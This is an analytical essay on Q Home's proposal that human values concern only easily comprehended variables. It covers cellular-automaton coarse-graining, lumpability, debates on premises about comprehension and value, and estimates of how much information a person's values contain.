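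Predicting a system in this way does not require knowing how it works. *Simulating is not always understanding* (Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues, 2026) compares two models of the cell cycle in frog embryos, one with 13 free parameters and one with three. Both produce similar oscillations, so a good fit does not show that the detailed model has the right mechanism. This is a serious problem for biologists but not for Q Home, whose claim is only about how variables behave.

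Some conceivable basic laws would not lead to simple large-scale behaviour. The hopping model uses the same seven probabilities at every place and time, but basic laws could instead have a separate clause for each diamond, so that one crumbled on a certain date and another floated away. Such laws could be arbitrarily long, and averaging would not remove their effects. So the physics supports only the claim that if the basic laws are the same everywhere and act mainly between neighbours, most of their complications disappear at larger scales. Our world seems to meet this condition, but Q Home's principle is supposed to be true of humans however wrong their beliefs about the world are, so physics alone can't establish it.

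### Coarse-graining cellular automata

With cellular automata, researchers can check exactly whether a coarse description works. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), tried this on all 256 elementary rules for rows of black and white cells. They divided the row into groups of *N* cells, replaced each group with a single new cell according to some recipe *P*, and looked for a rule *B* that the new cells would follow. If *A* is the original rule, the recipe works when

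*P*(*A*<sup>*N*</sup>(*x*)) = *B*(*P*(*x*)) for every starting row *x*

This means running the original rule for *N* steps and then grouping the cells gives the same row as grouping them first and then running the new rule for one step. Israeli and Goldenfeld found a method that worked for 240 of the 256 rules.

One of these, rule 146, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and replaced each group with a single cell, which was black only if all three were black. The new row follows rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if both its neighbours are black, so every black patch shrinks from its edges at a constant rate. A small change to the original row can have effects that spread without limit, but if it leaves the grouped row unchanged, the black patches in the grouped row still shrink in exactly the same way.

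Rule 184 is a cellular automaton that models traffic on a one-lane road in a simple way, with each car moving forward whenever the space ahead is empty. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), Israeli and Goldenfeld group its cells in pairs and give the new cells three colours, which correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and traffic jams. A driver who cares about jams could use this description to follow them without tracking individual cars.

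Coarse-graining is less useful than the figure of 240 suggests. Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, so no general method can answer every question about its long-term behaviour. Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained it with a recipe that turns the pattern white-black-white-black-white into a black cell and every other group of five cells into a white one. That pattern can appear only in the starting row, so the new row is entirely white after one step, which is perfectly predictable but tells an observer almost nothing. Another of their recipes for rule 110 simplifies very little, merging 64 patterns into 63 colours.

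The 16 failures include rule 30, on which the language models in Finzi and colleagues' experiment made no progress. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched all groups of up to seven cells for ways to reduce one elementary rule to another and still found none for these 16. They left open whether larger groups would work.

Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that almost every automaton has a coarse description at a large enough scale. For groups of three cells, the table giving each group's next state has 512 entries of three bits each, or 1,536 bits in all. But a short program can generate the whole table from the original rule, which takes only eight bits to specify. In their experiments, tables with short descriptions relative to their size were easier to coarse-grain.

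This reasoning starts from a short basic rule, and the results were less encouraging for longer ones. When Israeli and Goldenfeld allowed the cells more colours, which makes the rule longer, they needed larger groups before some patterns became impossible, as one did in rule 110. They estimated that the necessary group size grows roughly as *S*/log *S*, where *S* is the number of colours. If the laws of physics were like this and could be arbitrarily complicated, there would be no limit to how far we might have to zoom out before anything became simple, but in our world a diamond is already large enough to behave simply.

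A single automaton often has several valid coarse descriptions. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the system determines which descriptions work, and that observers choose among them according to their interests. Similarly, physics might explain why some variables are simple enough for people to follow, but not why people care about some of them and not others.

### When small details decide large outcomes

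Machta and colleagues traced the loss of detail in their two models to the gap between the scale of the basic events and the scale of observation. A one-carat diamond, for example, is about forty million times as wide as the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms. Much of what people care about has no such gap. One remark can spoil a dinner for five, because five people are too few for their moods to average out. The cosmologist George Ellis observes in *Physics and the Real World* (2005) that physics and chemistry have reliable large-scale laws, but psychology and sociology do not.

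There is an exact condition for a coarse description to be complete in itself. Suppose a system moves at random between microstates, and the chance of each move depends only on the present microstate. Someone then sorts the microstates into groups. The grouping is strongly lumpable if every microstate in a group has the same chance of moving to each other group. In symbols, for any two groups *A* and *B*,

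Σ<sub>*y*∈*B*</sub> *P*(*x* → *y*) is the same for every *x* in *A*

where *P*(*x* → *y*) is the probability of moving from microstate *x* to microstate *y*. A theorem by John Kemeny and Laurie Snell, which *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) presents, says that this is exactly the condition under which the present group is all one needs to predict the next, wherever the system starts. If the condition fails, then for at least some starting points the history of the system contains extra information about its future.

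For example, suppose four numbered balls are divided between two boxes. At each step, someone picks a number at random and moves that ball to the other box. The 16 microstates fall into five groups according to how many balls are in the left box. If there are three, the chance of having two after the next step is 3/4, whichever three they are. The chances depend only on the count in the other groups too, so the grouping is lumpable. If ball 4 is glued to its box, the chance of going from three to two is 2/4 when ball 4 is one of the three and 3/4 when it is not. The balls in the left box are as easy to count as before, but their number no longer determines the chances for the next step.

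According to *Software in the natural world* (2024), most coarse-grainings fail in this way. Temperature and traffic jams are therefore exceptions among all the variables one could define, and a short definition doesn't guarantee simple behaviour.

Chaos, the tendency of some systems to turn tiny differences into large ones, can break the condition. It is harmless as long as the differences stay within one group. *Prediction* (2010) points out that an office contains about 10<sup>25</sup> air molecules, and that the path of each becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The temperature of the room can still stay steady. But a couple planning an outdoor wedding in six weeks may care whether it will rain. Two states of the atmosphere that no weather station can tell apart today may lead to a dry afternoon and a downpour, so they start in the same group and end up in different ones. In principle,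 even a distant digit of a physical constant could determine whether it rains on the wedding.

Suppose a lottery for a house depends on a single radioactive atom with a half-life of one hour, which a machine monitors from eleven o'clock until noon. Ticket A wins if the atom decays and ticket B wins if it does not, but the machine does not reveal the result until the evening. During the afternoon, the holder of ticket A knows only that she is waiting. In some of the microstates in which she is waiting, the machine has recorded a win and she is certain to get the house, while in the others it has recorded a loss and she never will. The group "waiting for the result" therefore breaks the lumpability condition.

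Before eleven o'clock the condition holds, at least on the standard view of quantum mechanics, because every microstate gives her the same chance of one half. (In Bohm's interpretation, the hidden positions of particles already settle the result, so the condition fails in the morning too.) But this does not help her predict the winner, because lumpability means only that the present group fixes the probabilities, which may be no better than a coin toss.

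### Q Home's answer about noise

In *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, Q Home describes everything that people can comprehend or optimise as a bubble of simplicity in a possibly infinite sea of complexity. Q Home calls whatever lies outside the bubble "noise", and says that people need to predict it because it might accidentally build up into a catastrophe, but do not care about its internal structure.

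This is a good description of what the ticket holder values. She wants the house and would not mind if the machine used a different atom or tossed a coin. Whether she owns the house is also a simple variable in most respects. It has two states, anyone can check which is true, and it will probably stay the same for years after the draw.

But the answer requires weakening Q Home's claim about behaviour. If a town held such a lottery every week, the results would have no more pattern than the tosses of the gambler's penny, and only the rule that gives the chances would be simple. The claim should therefore be that human-relevant variables behave simply apart from noise. For some of these variables, the noise determines nearly everything people want to know.

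Q Home also accepts that people need a good model of the noise, and that model may not be simple. For the lottery, it is a single number, one half. For a virus, it may be much more complicated, because a few genetic changes can determine whether the virus causes a harmless infection or a pandemic. Hardly anyone cares about a virus's genetic code for its own sake, so this is no objection to Q Home's claim about values. But people who want to protect their friends from the virus may still need somebody to study its genes in detail.

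## The argument that people can care only about what they can comprehend

Q Home's argument starts from people, not physics, so if it works, it would also work in a world with very different laws. Q Home gives some of its steps in *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* and others in the discussion below the post. Put together, they are:

1. Nobody can form a preference about something they cannot consider.
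2. If something was too hard for people in the past to comprehend or optimise, it could not have become part of their values.
3. New values always grow out of old ones. When people start to care about something harder, it is because it resembles something easier that they already cared about.
4. Therefore, people's present values are unlikely to concern anything that is hard to comprehend or optimise, unless it is connected to something simpler.

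The conclusion is meant to hold even for things people learned to control only after human values had formed. Physicists can now entangle atoms on purpose, but nobody could while those values were forming, so Q Home would not expect people to care about entanglement for its own sake.

### What "could in principle" means

Q Home's example of cave people and "stone knives made of quantum waves" shows that a variable's ease doesn't depend on the words used to describe it. The number of knives is the same as the number of knives made of quantum waves, so a person who can raise one can raise the other. Q Home's second example is the red-lipped batfish, which walks along the seabed. Anyone could easily comprehend how it normally behaves, including people who will never look into it.

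This reading makes the conclusion more plausible, because a variable with one easy description counts as easy even if its other descriptions are hard. But it also opens a gap between Premise 1 and the conclusion. Premise 1 is about what people can consider, and people consider things under particular descriptions. The cave people, for example, could consider knives but not quantum waves. So the premise limits the descriptions under which people care about things, while the conclusion is about how the things themselves behave.

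Suppose a man wants the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of pi to be a seven because seven is his lucky number. He can easily consider this, since he knows what pi and digits are, but probably nobody will ever compute the digit, and nobody can change it. When another commenter, TsviBT, raised a related objection about friendship, Q Home answered that people who seem to care about incomprehensible things really care about their comprehensible properties. Being a seven is a comprehensible property, so if a comprehensible property is enough, premise 1 allows people to care about variables they can neither predict nor influence.

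### Why Q Home calls the principle a priori

Q Home considers the comprehension principle a priori true of humans, meaning that one can know it without checking it against observation, but calls it empirical in one sense because it is false of some value systems. For example, an engineer could presumably build a machine that wants the number of atoms in a distant star to be odd, and this machine would violate the principle from the moment it was switched on. According to Q Home, the principle holds for all agents whose intelligence and values develop gradually and who never completely abandon their past values, a condition that humans meet but the machine does not.

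The reasoning resembles Immanuel Kant's proposal that objects must conform to our knowledge of them, rather than the reverse. Q Home argues that our concepts can refer to something only if the world has certain properties, so we can learn about the world by examining our concepts. If no part of the world were simple enough to handle, our values would be incoherent and we could neither understand nor control anything.

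This shows at most that some variables are manageable, not that people value only those. A woman can coherently want peace in a distant country whose politics she can neither predict nor affect. Premises 2 and 3 are also claims about human history and psychology, which people could hardly know without observation. Q Home can still fairly say that the principle does not depend on any particular theory of physics.

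### Ranking variables

To make the principle usable, Q Home ranks variables by difficulty. The procedure starts from variables that describe what a person perceives and a list of properties that make such variables easy to follow, such as slow and continuous movement. It then ranks any other variable, observed or latent, by how well its behaviour fits the list. The easiest variables form a class called *V*<sub>1</sub>, the next easiest form *V*<sub>2</sub>, and so on up to *V*<sub>*n*</sub>. Actions are variables too, so the same procedure ranks them from *A*<sub>1</sub> to *A*<sub>*n*</sub>. If changes in an action go together with changes in some variable, the action can optimise that variable, and the action's rank shows how easy this is. Q Home admits that the definition is incomplete.

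Q Home ranks another variable from *Super Mario Bros.* between Mario's position and the value of the random number generator. It connects an event at one exact pixel with the position, measured in fractions of a pixel, of an object somewhere else. Few players would care about it. Speedrunners, who compete to finish games as quickly as possible, do study such details, but their goal is a fast time, which is very easy to understand.

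Q Home compares the search for human-relevant variables to a common way of cheating at video games. A player who wants infinite lives uses a memory scanner, a program that lists every number the game has stored. She deliberately loses a life and discards every number that did not go down. She repeats this, then gains a life and discards every number that did not go up, then waits and discards every number that changed. The console that ran *Super Mario Bros.* had 2,048 bytes of working memory. If one irrelevant byte in ten happened to go down each time, about two irrelevant bytes would remain after three lost lives.

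The filter often leaves at least two relevant numbers, the actual number of lives and the number shown on the screen. It cannot separate them because they rise and fall together, which is the same problem as with the diamond and its image. The player has to overwrite each in turn to see which one keeps Mario alive.

But the player has a big advantage because she already knows what she is looking for and can lose a life whenever she likes. Q Home's filter would select only for simple behaviour. It would keep the position of every pebble on a beach because pebbles stay put, even though hardly anyone cares where they are. So even if Q Home is right, simple behaviour is only a necessary condition for being human-relevant, and another criterion is needed to pick out the variables that people value.

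### Five stronger claims

In an appendix to *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, Q Home presents five further claims as the main consequences of the principle. Most of them need support that the argument does not provide.

| Claim | Q Home's reason | Does it follow from the premises? |
|---|---|---|
| A few fairly simple properties determine how easy a variable is | The factors that make things hard for people are fairly simple | No, it rests on everyday observation |
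| A few dimensions are enough to rank variables | Human comprehension and action do not seem to have many dimensions | No, it rests on introspection |
| There are no large gaps in difficulty between variables | New values grow out of similar, easier ones | Partly, if premise 3 is true |
| The whole collection is small, because variables share structure or because some matter less than others | Otherwise our values would feel like an endless list of obscure rules | No, it rests on introspection |
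| People can optimise complex variables separately from simple ones | Otherwise technology would be incompatible with all older values | No, it rests on history |

If speed were the only property that mattered, a variable that combined a hundred balls would have a hundred dimensions, one for each ball's speed. Q Home claims that a few numbers, or perhaps just one, could replace the hundred without losing much. The evidence is that people's understanding of things does not feel as if it has many dimensions. But people can recognise thousands of faces and can barely explain how, so introspection seems to miss much of what the brain keeps track of.

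The claim that the collection is small has the same weakness. Most adults know how close to stand to a stranger, a friend or a boss, on a train or at a funeral, without feeling that they are consulting a list of rules. Written out, that list might be very long. So the fact that our values don't feel like a long list is only weak evidence that they aren't one.

Premise 3 better supports the claim that there are no large gaps. If every value grew out of a similar one, the history of someone's values contains no sudden jumps in difficulty. But people also lose values. A man who moved from nursery rhymes to folk songs to Bach's fugues may no longer care about folk songs, which leaves a gap in what he values now.

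Technology offers examples for and against the last claim. Few callers understand how a telephone manipulates electrons, but they can still use it to talk to their mothers. But oil companies spent decades adding lead to petrol to make engines run smoothly, and the lead damaged children's brains. So the history of technology shows that people can often keep complex processes from affecting the simple things they care about, but not that they always can.

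### Can people want what they have not considered?

Premise 1 was already widely accepted in the thirteenth century, when philosophers disagreed about whether the intellect or the will was the higher power but agreed that nobody wills what they do not know. In *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas held that the intellect and the will move each other, and he used the premise to explain how this can start without an infinite regress. He argued that the intellect comes first, because every act of will needs a prior apprehension, but not every apprehension needs a prior act of will.

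Psychologists have since questioned this order. In *Feeling and Thinking* (1980), Robert Zajonc argued that people's likes and dislikes may be fairly independent of the perception and thinking that supposedly produce them, and may even come first. Some of the evidence concerns the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more after encountering them repeatedly. According to *Mere Exposure*, the effect appears across cultures and species, even when people are unaware of having seen the thing.

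If "consider" means "think about consciously", these results make premise 1 doubtful, at least for simple likings. Q Home could reply that a brief liking for a shape is not yet a value, but many lasting attachments probably begin with likings that nobody thought through. The premise is easier to defend if "consider" means only that the brain registers the thing. It is then a much weaker claim, because the brain can register something without comprehending it.

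The experiments count against the idea that people must comprehend something before they can care about it, but not against the conclusion that people care about simple variables. A preference for a familiar shape over a new one depends on a variable that would be extremely easy to follow in plain view.

### Delicious food

The most sustained criticism of premise 2 came from David Manheim, who researches risks from AI. He pointed out that people have wanted delicious food for millennia without understanding the chemistry of food or the brain. They couldn't optimise deliciousness directly either, but they tried different things and kept what they liked, and over time cooking traditions got better at meeting a goal that nobody understood very well. If he is right, people can value something, and even get more of it, without comprehending it.

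Q Home replied that comprehending something requires only a grasp of how it normally behaves. If people also had to know all its causes, everything would be about equally incomprehensible. Q Home then distinguished three things that a person might care about:

- how food tastes
- that particular chemicals produce particular tastes
- that whatever connection now exists between chemicals and tastes stays the same

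Someone might need to know chemistry to care about particular chemicals, but not to care about the other two. A man who could not name one chemical in a strawberry still wants the present connection to continue if he would be horrified by strawberries starting to taste of soap.

Q Home also distinguished how stimulating, novel or addictive an experience is from how good it is in a vaguer sense. People in the Stone Age could already understand and control the first three qualities to a limited extent, since anyone could make their experiences worse by going hungry or not sleeping. The vaguer kind of goodness is a matter of aesthetic taste, which Q Home regarded as a more complicated value that grew out of simpler ones.

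Research on how technology improves supports Manheim's point that people can optimise things they don't understand. One example is manioc, a root that can release cyanide unless people prepare it properly. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who found that people pass down the preparation method without knowing the reasons for some of its steps.

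Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex tested how far this can go in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*. In their first experiment, 450 people, arranged in chains of five, tried to earn as much money as possible by choosing four settings. Each person made five attempts and could see the last two choices of the person before them in the chain, along with the payoffs. One group adjusted the weights on a digital wheel and earned more when it rolled down a track faster. Another group saw only four abstract sliders, with the same payoffs as the wheel. For the last group, the researchers matched payoffs to slider settings at random, so there was nothing to understand.

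Payoffs rose along the chains in all three groups, by about 1.2 pence per generation with the wheel, 1.6 with the structured sliders and 1.3 with the random ones. People in the random group still earned about 11 pence less than those who had sliders with a pattern. Part of this gap arose because many people began with evenly spaced settings, which happened to work well for the wheel. Saral and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with another 450 people, in which the wheel had unequal weights and slower was better. Payoffs again rose in every group, and the advantage of having a pattern shrank to about 4 pence.

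*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* pointed out that, in earlier versions of the wheel task, participants with a Western education knew some physics and formed ideas about how the wheel worked. Olivier Morin, a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, similarly argued that an imperfect understanding is still an understanding. Neither objection applies to the random sliders, because knowing physics could not have helped participants with them.

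So premise 2 is wrong if it means that people must understand how to produce a thing before they can value or pursue it. But the random sliders also give Q Home some support. The four sliders had 12 positions each, which makes 20,736 possible settings, and a full description of how settings determined payoffs would have to list nearly all of them separately. The participants, however, wanted money, and they could see their payoff at a glance. Similarly, the connection between ingredients and taste may be extremely complicated, but the person eating knows at once whether the food is delicious.

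But understanding how something normally behaves doesn't always prepare people for unfamiliar cases. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* notes that people who follow a technique without understanding it may be unable to adapt it when their materials or surroundings change. Similarly, someone who knows how food normally tastes may have no idea what they would think of a food unlike any they have tried. Manheim thought this was a central problem for AI alignment because he expected simple guesses about human values to get less accurate the further they go from familiar cases.

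### Do new values always grow out of old ones?

Q Home's evidence for premise 3 is mostly personal. Q Home cares about subtle pleasures because they resemble plainer ones, complex ideas of fairness because they resemble simpler ones, and real strawberries because they resemble the look and taste of strawberries. Q Home adds that prehistoric people already had friendship, love and adventure, and that huge advances in knowledge since then have not changed human values very much.

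Even if premise 3 is true, it cannot set a limit by itself, because many small steps can add up to a large one. Suppose each generation came to care about things that were 1% harder than those its parents cared about. After 1,000 generations, or roughly 25,000 years, the things people cared about would be about 21,000 times as hard. Only premise 2 could stop this, if it ruled out whatever was too hard for each generation. The limit therefore comes from what people can handle, and premise 3 adds only that values approach it gradually.

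The exception for things connected to something simpler is also hard to define. A mathematician may care deeply about the monster group, an algebraic object with about 8 × 10<sup>53</sup> elements. Q Home could say that the mathematician loves it because it resembles patterns she enjoyed as a child, and this may well be true. But one could explain nearly any value this way, so the exception could cover almost every counterexample unless Q Home says what counts as a connection. In *Half-baked idea*, the exception was for people with "special philosophical reasons" to care about some obscure variable, which at least makes it clear that some values do not fit.

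Q Home's best argument that values are old came in reply to Charlie Steiner, who had pointed out that what is easy to optimise depends on technology. Pink paint, for example, is easy to get today only because a large industry makes it. Q Home answered that either technology has never changed what is easy at a deep level, or people have never relied on it for most of their fundamental values. Otherwise, we would see life before technology as almost empty of value. Most people probably don't, since they can easily imagine a hunter-gatherer with a happy family and good friends. This supports the claim that most fundamental values are old, but some could still be both new and complicated.

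### Does the brain's own machinery count as comprehension?

Q Home first thought Manheim was disputing that simple factors determine what is easy to comprehend. Manheim replied that he was denying a more basic claim, that comprehension limits values at all. When Q Home wrote that people should be able to reason about their values in order to pursue them, Manheim objected that this confused what people should be able to do with what they can do. In his view, human values are whatever people pursue when they have the options, and may be neither stable nor coherent. He argued that people judge each option with brain machinery they do not comprehend, then make up good-sounding reasons afterwards.

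Q Home responded by widening the meaning of "comprehend". If someone has an oracle, a device that solves certain problems without showing how, we can count it as part of that person's ability to solve problems. Likewise, we can count whatever turns the sight of the *Mona Lisa* into the judgement "this is beautiful" as part of a person's ability to comprehend. People do not know how this process works, but Q Home saw no example in which their values depended on knowing. For example, to look for the most delicious food, a person needs to know only that some foods taste better than others.

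This is a fair point about what people need to know, but it doesn't show that the machinery counts as comprehension. On a profile page, Q Home imagines someone who knows no calculus and receives a black box that solves calculus problems. Even if the box were wired into the person's brain, Q Home writes, the person would still not understand calculus, because the box would remain opaque to the rest of the mind. The machinery of taste is opaque in the same way. The two positions are compatible if "comprehend" in the principle means only being able to get an answer, since the person with the box can solve calculus problems without understanding calculus.

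When "comprehend" is defined this broadly, the principle can't be false. Imagine a woman who loved half of the 20,736 slider settings and hated the rest, with no pattern. Some process in her brain would have to produce these reactions, so by definition she would comprehend what she cared about. Q Home came close to accepting this, writing that the complexity of human cognition must limit values because cognition produces them, and asking whether that wasn't "trivially true". It is, but it limits the complexity of values only by the size of the brain, which Yudkowsky had never disputed. It doesn't show that people can care only about what they comprehend easily.

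The wide meaning of "comprehend" also undermines the claim that a few simple properties determine how easy a variable is to comprehend. If comprehension includes the processes behind taste, a full measure of ease has to include everything those processes do, which may be very complicated. If it doesn't include them, people care about things they don't comprehend, as Manheim said.

Q Home acknowledges a contradiction here but does not consider it fatal, because people's values depend on the machinery only in limited ways. People remember exact experiences badly, enjoy very different ones, cannot access one another's, and have little control over their own. Poor memory and varied enjoyment suggest that small changes to an experience rarely matter. A diner who cannot remember exactly how last month's soup tasted will hardly mind if this month's is slightly different. The lack of access and control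 is weaker evidence. A patient's severe pain can matter enormously to her even if she cannot control it and nobody else can feel it. Some of the judgements that Q Home assigns to the machinery, such as whether a being is conscious, are also very important.

The principle works better if "comprehend" means understanding how a variable behaves, not the machinery behind it. The rule that picks out delicious food from its chemistry may be as complicated as the machinery of taste, and Manheim is right that nobody comprehends it. But deliciousness usually behaves simply. A dish that tasted good yesterday will probably taste good today, and anyone who eats it can tell. Q Home's conclusion can therefore be true of how most human-relevant variables behave even if it is false of the rules that pick them out.

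Premise 2 also has a weaker version that avoids Manheim's objection. People acquire many of their values through feedback, and feedback requires a difference that somebody can detect. Nobody in the Stone Age could detect bacteria, but people could smell rotten meat, and they came to hate the smell. People could not have come to care in this way about a variable that never made a detectable difference to anyone, such as the distance between two particular carbon atoms in a diamond.

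Detecting a variable is much easier than comprehending or optimising it, so this version allows people to care about the fall of a coin or peace in a distant country. It does not cover every value either, since many people care about the souls of the dead, which nobody can detect. They seem to have extended their concern for living people to souls, as we would expect from premise 3.

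## How much information a person's values can contain

On any view, the size of the brain limits how much information a person's values can contain. It matters whether that limit is a few thousand bits or a few quadrillion, because an engineer could hope to write down only the former by hand.

The argument for the limit is a matter of counting. Imagine a table of every situation a person could meet in the next minute, described as finely as the senses can register, together with the choice the person would make in each. It would have far more rows than there are atoms in the universe. Its Kolmogorov complexity would still be limited, because a program could print it by simulating the person's brain in one situation after another. Therefore,

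*K*(choices) ≤ *K*(brain) + *C*

where the constant *C* covers the simulator and the instructions for generating the situations. If the brain responds partly at random, the table can give probabilities instead.

The simulator has to contain the laws that brains obey, but complicated physics would add to *C* only if people's choices depended on the complications. As far as anyone can tell, nerve cells work by ordinary chemistry, which is insensitive to most of what happens at smaller scales.

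People's choices don't always reflect their values, since people also choose badly when they are tired or misinformed. To work out a person's values from their choices, the program would need further instructions for telling their aims from their mistakes. Nobody knows how long these instructions would be, but if they are short, a limit on the complexity of a person's choices also limits the complexity of their values. This doesn't limit the complexity of the things people care about, which may be far outside the brain.

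### Estimates in bits

The loosest estimate comes from the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, who argued in 1981 that an object with radius *R* and total energy *E* can contain at most

*I* = 2π*RE* / (*ħc* ln 2)

bits, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant and *c* is the speed of light. For a brain that weighs 1.5 kilograms and has a radius of 6.7 centimetres, this is about 2.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits. A cheese of the same size and weight has the same limit, so the number has nothing to do with thinking.

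A tighter estimate starts from synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells influence one another. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues) found at least 26 distinguishable strengths, which corresponds to 4.7 bits per synapse. *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same tissue with a different method. It compared pairs of synapses between the same two nerve fibres. Both synapses in a pair have the same history, so any difference in size shows how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength. This gave 24 distinguishable sizes and between 4.1 and 4.59 bits per synapse. The two methods agree well, but the second relied on only ten pairs and 288 synapses from a tiny piece of one brain region, the hippocampus.

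Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, count 5 bits for each of the brain's roughly 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, or 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits. This figure covers the strengths of the synapses but not which cells they connect. Picking out one cell among 10<sup>11</sup> takes about 37 bits, so a full wiring list could be eight times as long. But Zheng and Meister point out that most of the combinations counted this way would not make a working brain.

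They therefore also ask how information gets into the brain. Some comes from the genome, which has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each pair has four possibilities and so carries two bits, for a total of about 6.2 billion bits. This too is a generous estimate, because only a small part of the genome consists of genes, and not all of those are active in the brain.

The rest comes through the senses. Zheng and Meister estimate that people take in and act on about 10 bits per second. A good typist, for example, copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that such figures count only what changes the outcome of the task, so they leave out how hard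 the typist hits each key. At 10 bits per second, someone awake for 16 hours a day takes in about 17 billion bits in 80 years.

The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that people retain about two bits per second, or somewhat more than a billion bits in a lifetime. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes the experiments he analysed, in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music. Minutes or days later, they took tests sensitive enough to detect vague memories, and Landauer often compared their scores with those of people who had never seen the material. The rate was about the same for every kind of material. Merkle notes that the estimate leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle.

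The smallest estimate covers only what an adult has learned about English. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, put this at 12.5 million bits, with a range from 0.8 million to about 40 million. Grammar accounts for only about 700 bits. Nearly all the rest is word meanings, for which they assumed 40,000 words, each with 300 dimensions of meaning at one bit per dimension.

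| Estimate | Bits | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Bekenstein bound | 2.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> | The most that any object of a brain's size and weight could contain |
| Synaptic strengths | 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> | The brain's storage capacity, used or not |
| Lifetime intake | 1.7 × 10<sup>10</sup> | What a person could have learned |
| Genome | 6.2 × 10<sup>9</sup> | What a person could have inherited |
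| Landauer's estimate | Over 10<sup>9</sup> | What a person remembers |
| Language | 1.25 × 10<sup>7</sup> | What a person knows about one language |

### Which estimates bear on values

The estimates differ so much mainly because the first two measure how much information the brain could hold, while the others measure how much it does hold. Zheng and Meister conclude that the brain has about 10,000 times as much storage capacity as it needs, which would let it store information very inefficiently.

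Values come from inheritance and experience, so the most relevant limit is the genome plus the lifetime intake, about 23 billion bits or 3 gigabytes. This limit isn't strict, because accidents of growth also shape the brain, and the eyes alone collect about a billion bits per second, some of which might leave traces that no test of behaviour detects. Zheng and Meister answer this second possibility with an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, so that the lines they saw spanned about 40 degrees of orientation instead of 180. This rewired part of the kittens' visual cortex, but even a perfect adjustment to the new range would amount to only log<sub>2</sub>(180/40), or about two bits.

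The kittens are an easy case for that answer because the same adjustment applies across the whole field of view. A child who grows up with an anxious parent may absorb much that is less uniform. The figure of 10 bits per second is also only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and Zheng and Meister's table lists up to 45 for reading. But even a tenfold error would leave the total at about 200 billion bits, far below the capacity of the synapses.

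Values share this space with everything else a person knows. Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate gives an idea of how much space might be left for them. If someone had a separate liking or dislike, on a 32-level scale, for each of the 40,000 things they have a word for, storing these would take 200,000 bits, about as much as a short story. But people also care about combinations. They may like children and fireworks, but not children holding fireworks. The 40,000 words form about 800 million pairs, and storing one bit for each pair would use most of the capacity Landauer estimated for all of memory.

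The 200,000-bit figure is an estimate of conditional complexity because it excludes the information needed to specify what the words mean. Explaining what a child is, for example, would take many more bits. Mollica and Piantadosi's 300 bits per word probably do not cover this either, because they measure how far a word's meaning narrows down a space of possible meanings rather than the information needed to recognise a child.

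### Is the limit too large to be useful?

A limit of 23 billion bits, or about 3 gigabytes, is useless to anyone who hoped to write out or check a person's preferences by hand. It is almost three million times the length of Yudkowsky's imagined specification of worthwhile happiness.

The limit does, however, rule out values that follow no pattern and depend on more than a few dozen facts. If there were no pattern to which combinations of yes-or-no facts the diamond owner approved of, each additional fact would double the number of bits needed to describe her approval. With 34 facts, the description would take 2<sup>34</sup> bits, or about 17 billion, which is all she could take in during her life. If she could use the strength of every synapse in her brain to store the description, the maximum would be 48 facts.

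People care about far more than 48 things, so they must work out most of their preferences from patterns that each cover many cases. An observer who has seen some of their choices therefore has a chance of predicting others. The patterns may still be hard to find, since a few million bits of exceptions would fit easily within the limit.

### What the genome can specify

Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2022 that the genome cannot directly specify most of what people value. If he is right, the genome alone does not set the limit, even if evolution gave people their values. Using the genome's 6.2 billion bits as the limit would not make much difference to the total.

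Turner compared the genome to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will probably learn a concept of trees during training, but the engineer can't know in advance which part of the network will contain it, and so can't connect a reward to it. Similarly, a child learns what death is, but the concept's location in the brain can't be known in advance, so genes can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and produces fear. But the nerves from the eye are in a predictable place, so genes could specify a crude detector for cute faces that triggers pleasure.

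Turner thought the genes could not rely on each concept forming in roughly the same place in everyone, because the brains of people born blind develop a very different layout. If love of one's family depended on a circuit wired to the place where the concept of a person usually forms, people born blind should lack that love, but they don't.

Critics have suggested two ways around the problem. To pick out the concept of a tree, the genes might build a few crude templates of one and connect the reward to whichever cells respond to them most strongly. The genes could also use older systems that regulated hunger, fear and mating long before animals had a large cortex. A newer part of the brain that learns to predict these bodily states will form concepts that are already tied to them. For example, the thought of an armed stranger makes the heart race, although no gene contains the concept of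 a weapon. The second suggestion is more convincing and fits a weaker version of Turner's claim, in which the genes supply bodily signals and a way of learning, and people come to care about most things through experience.

*The heritability of human values* criticises Turner's wider theory from the standpoint of behaviour genetics. In a comment on the essay, one reader guesses that describing the inborn reward circuits might take thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), and that describing everything an adult likes might take millions or billions. A billion lines seems too many, because even at one bit per character, lines of 40 characters would come to 40 billion bits, more than twice the lifetime intake.

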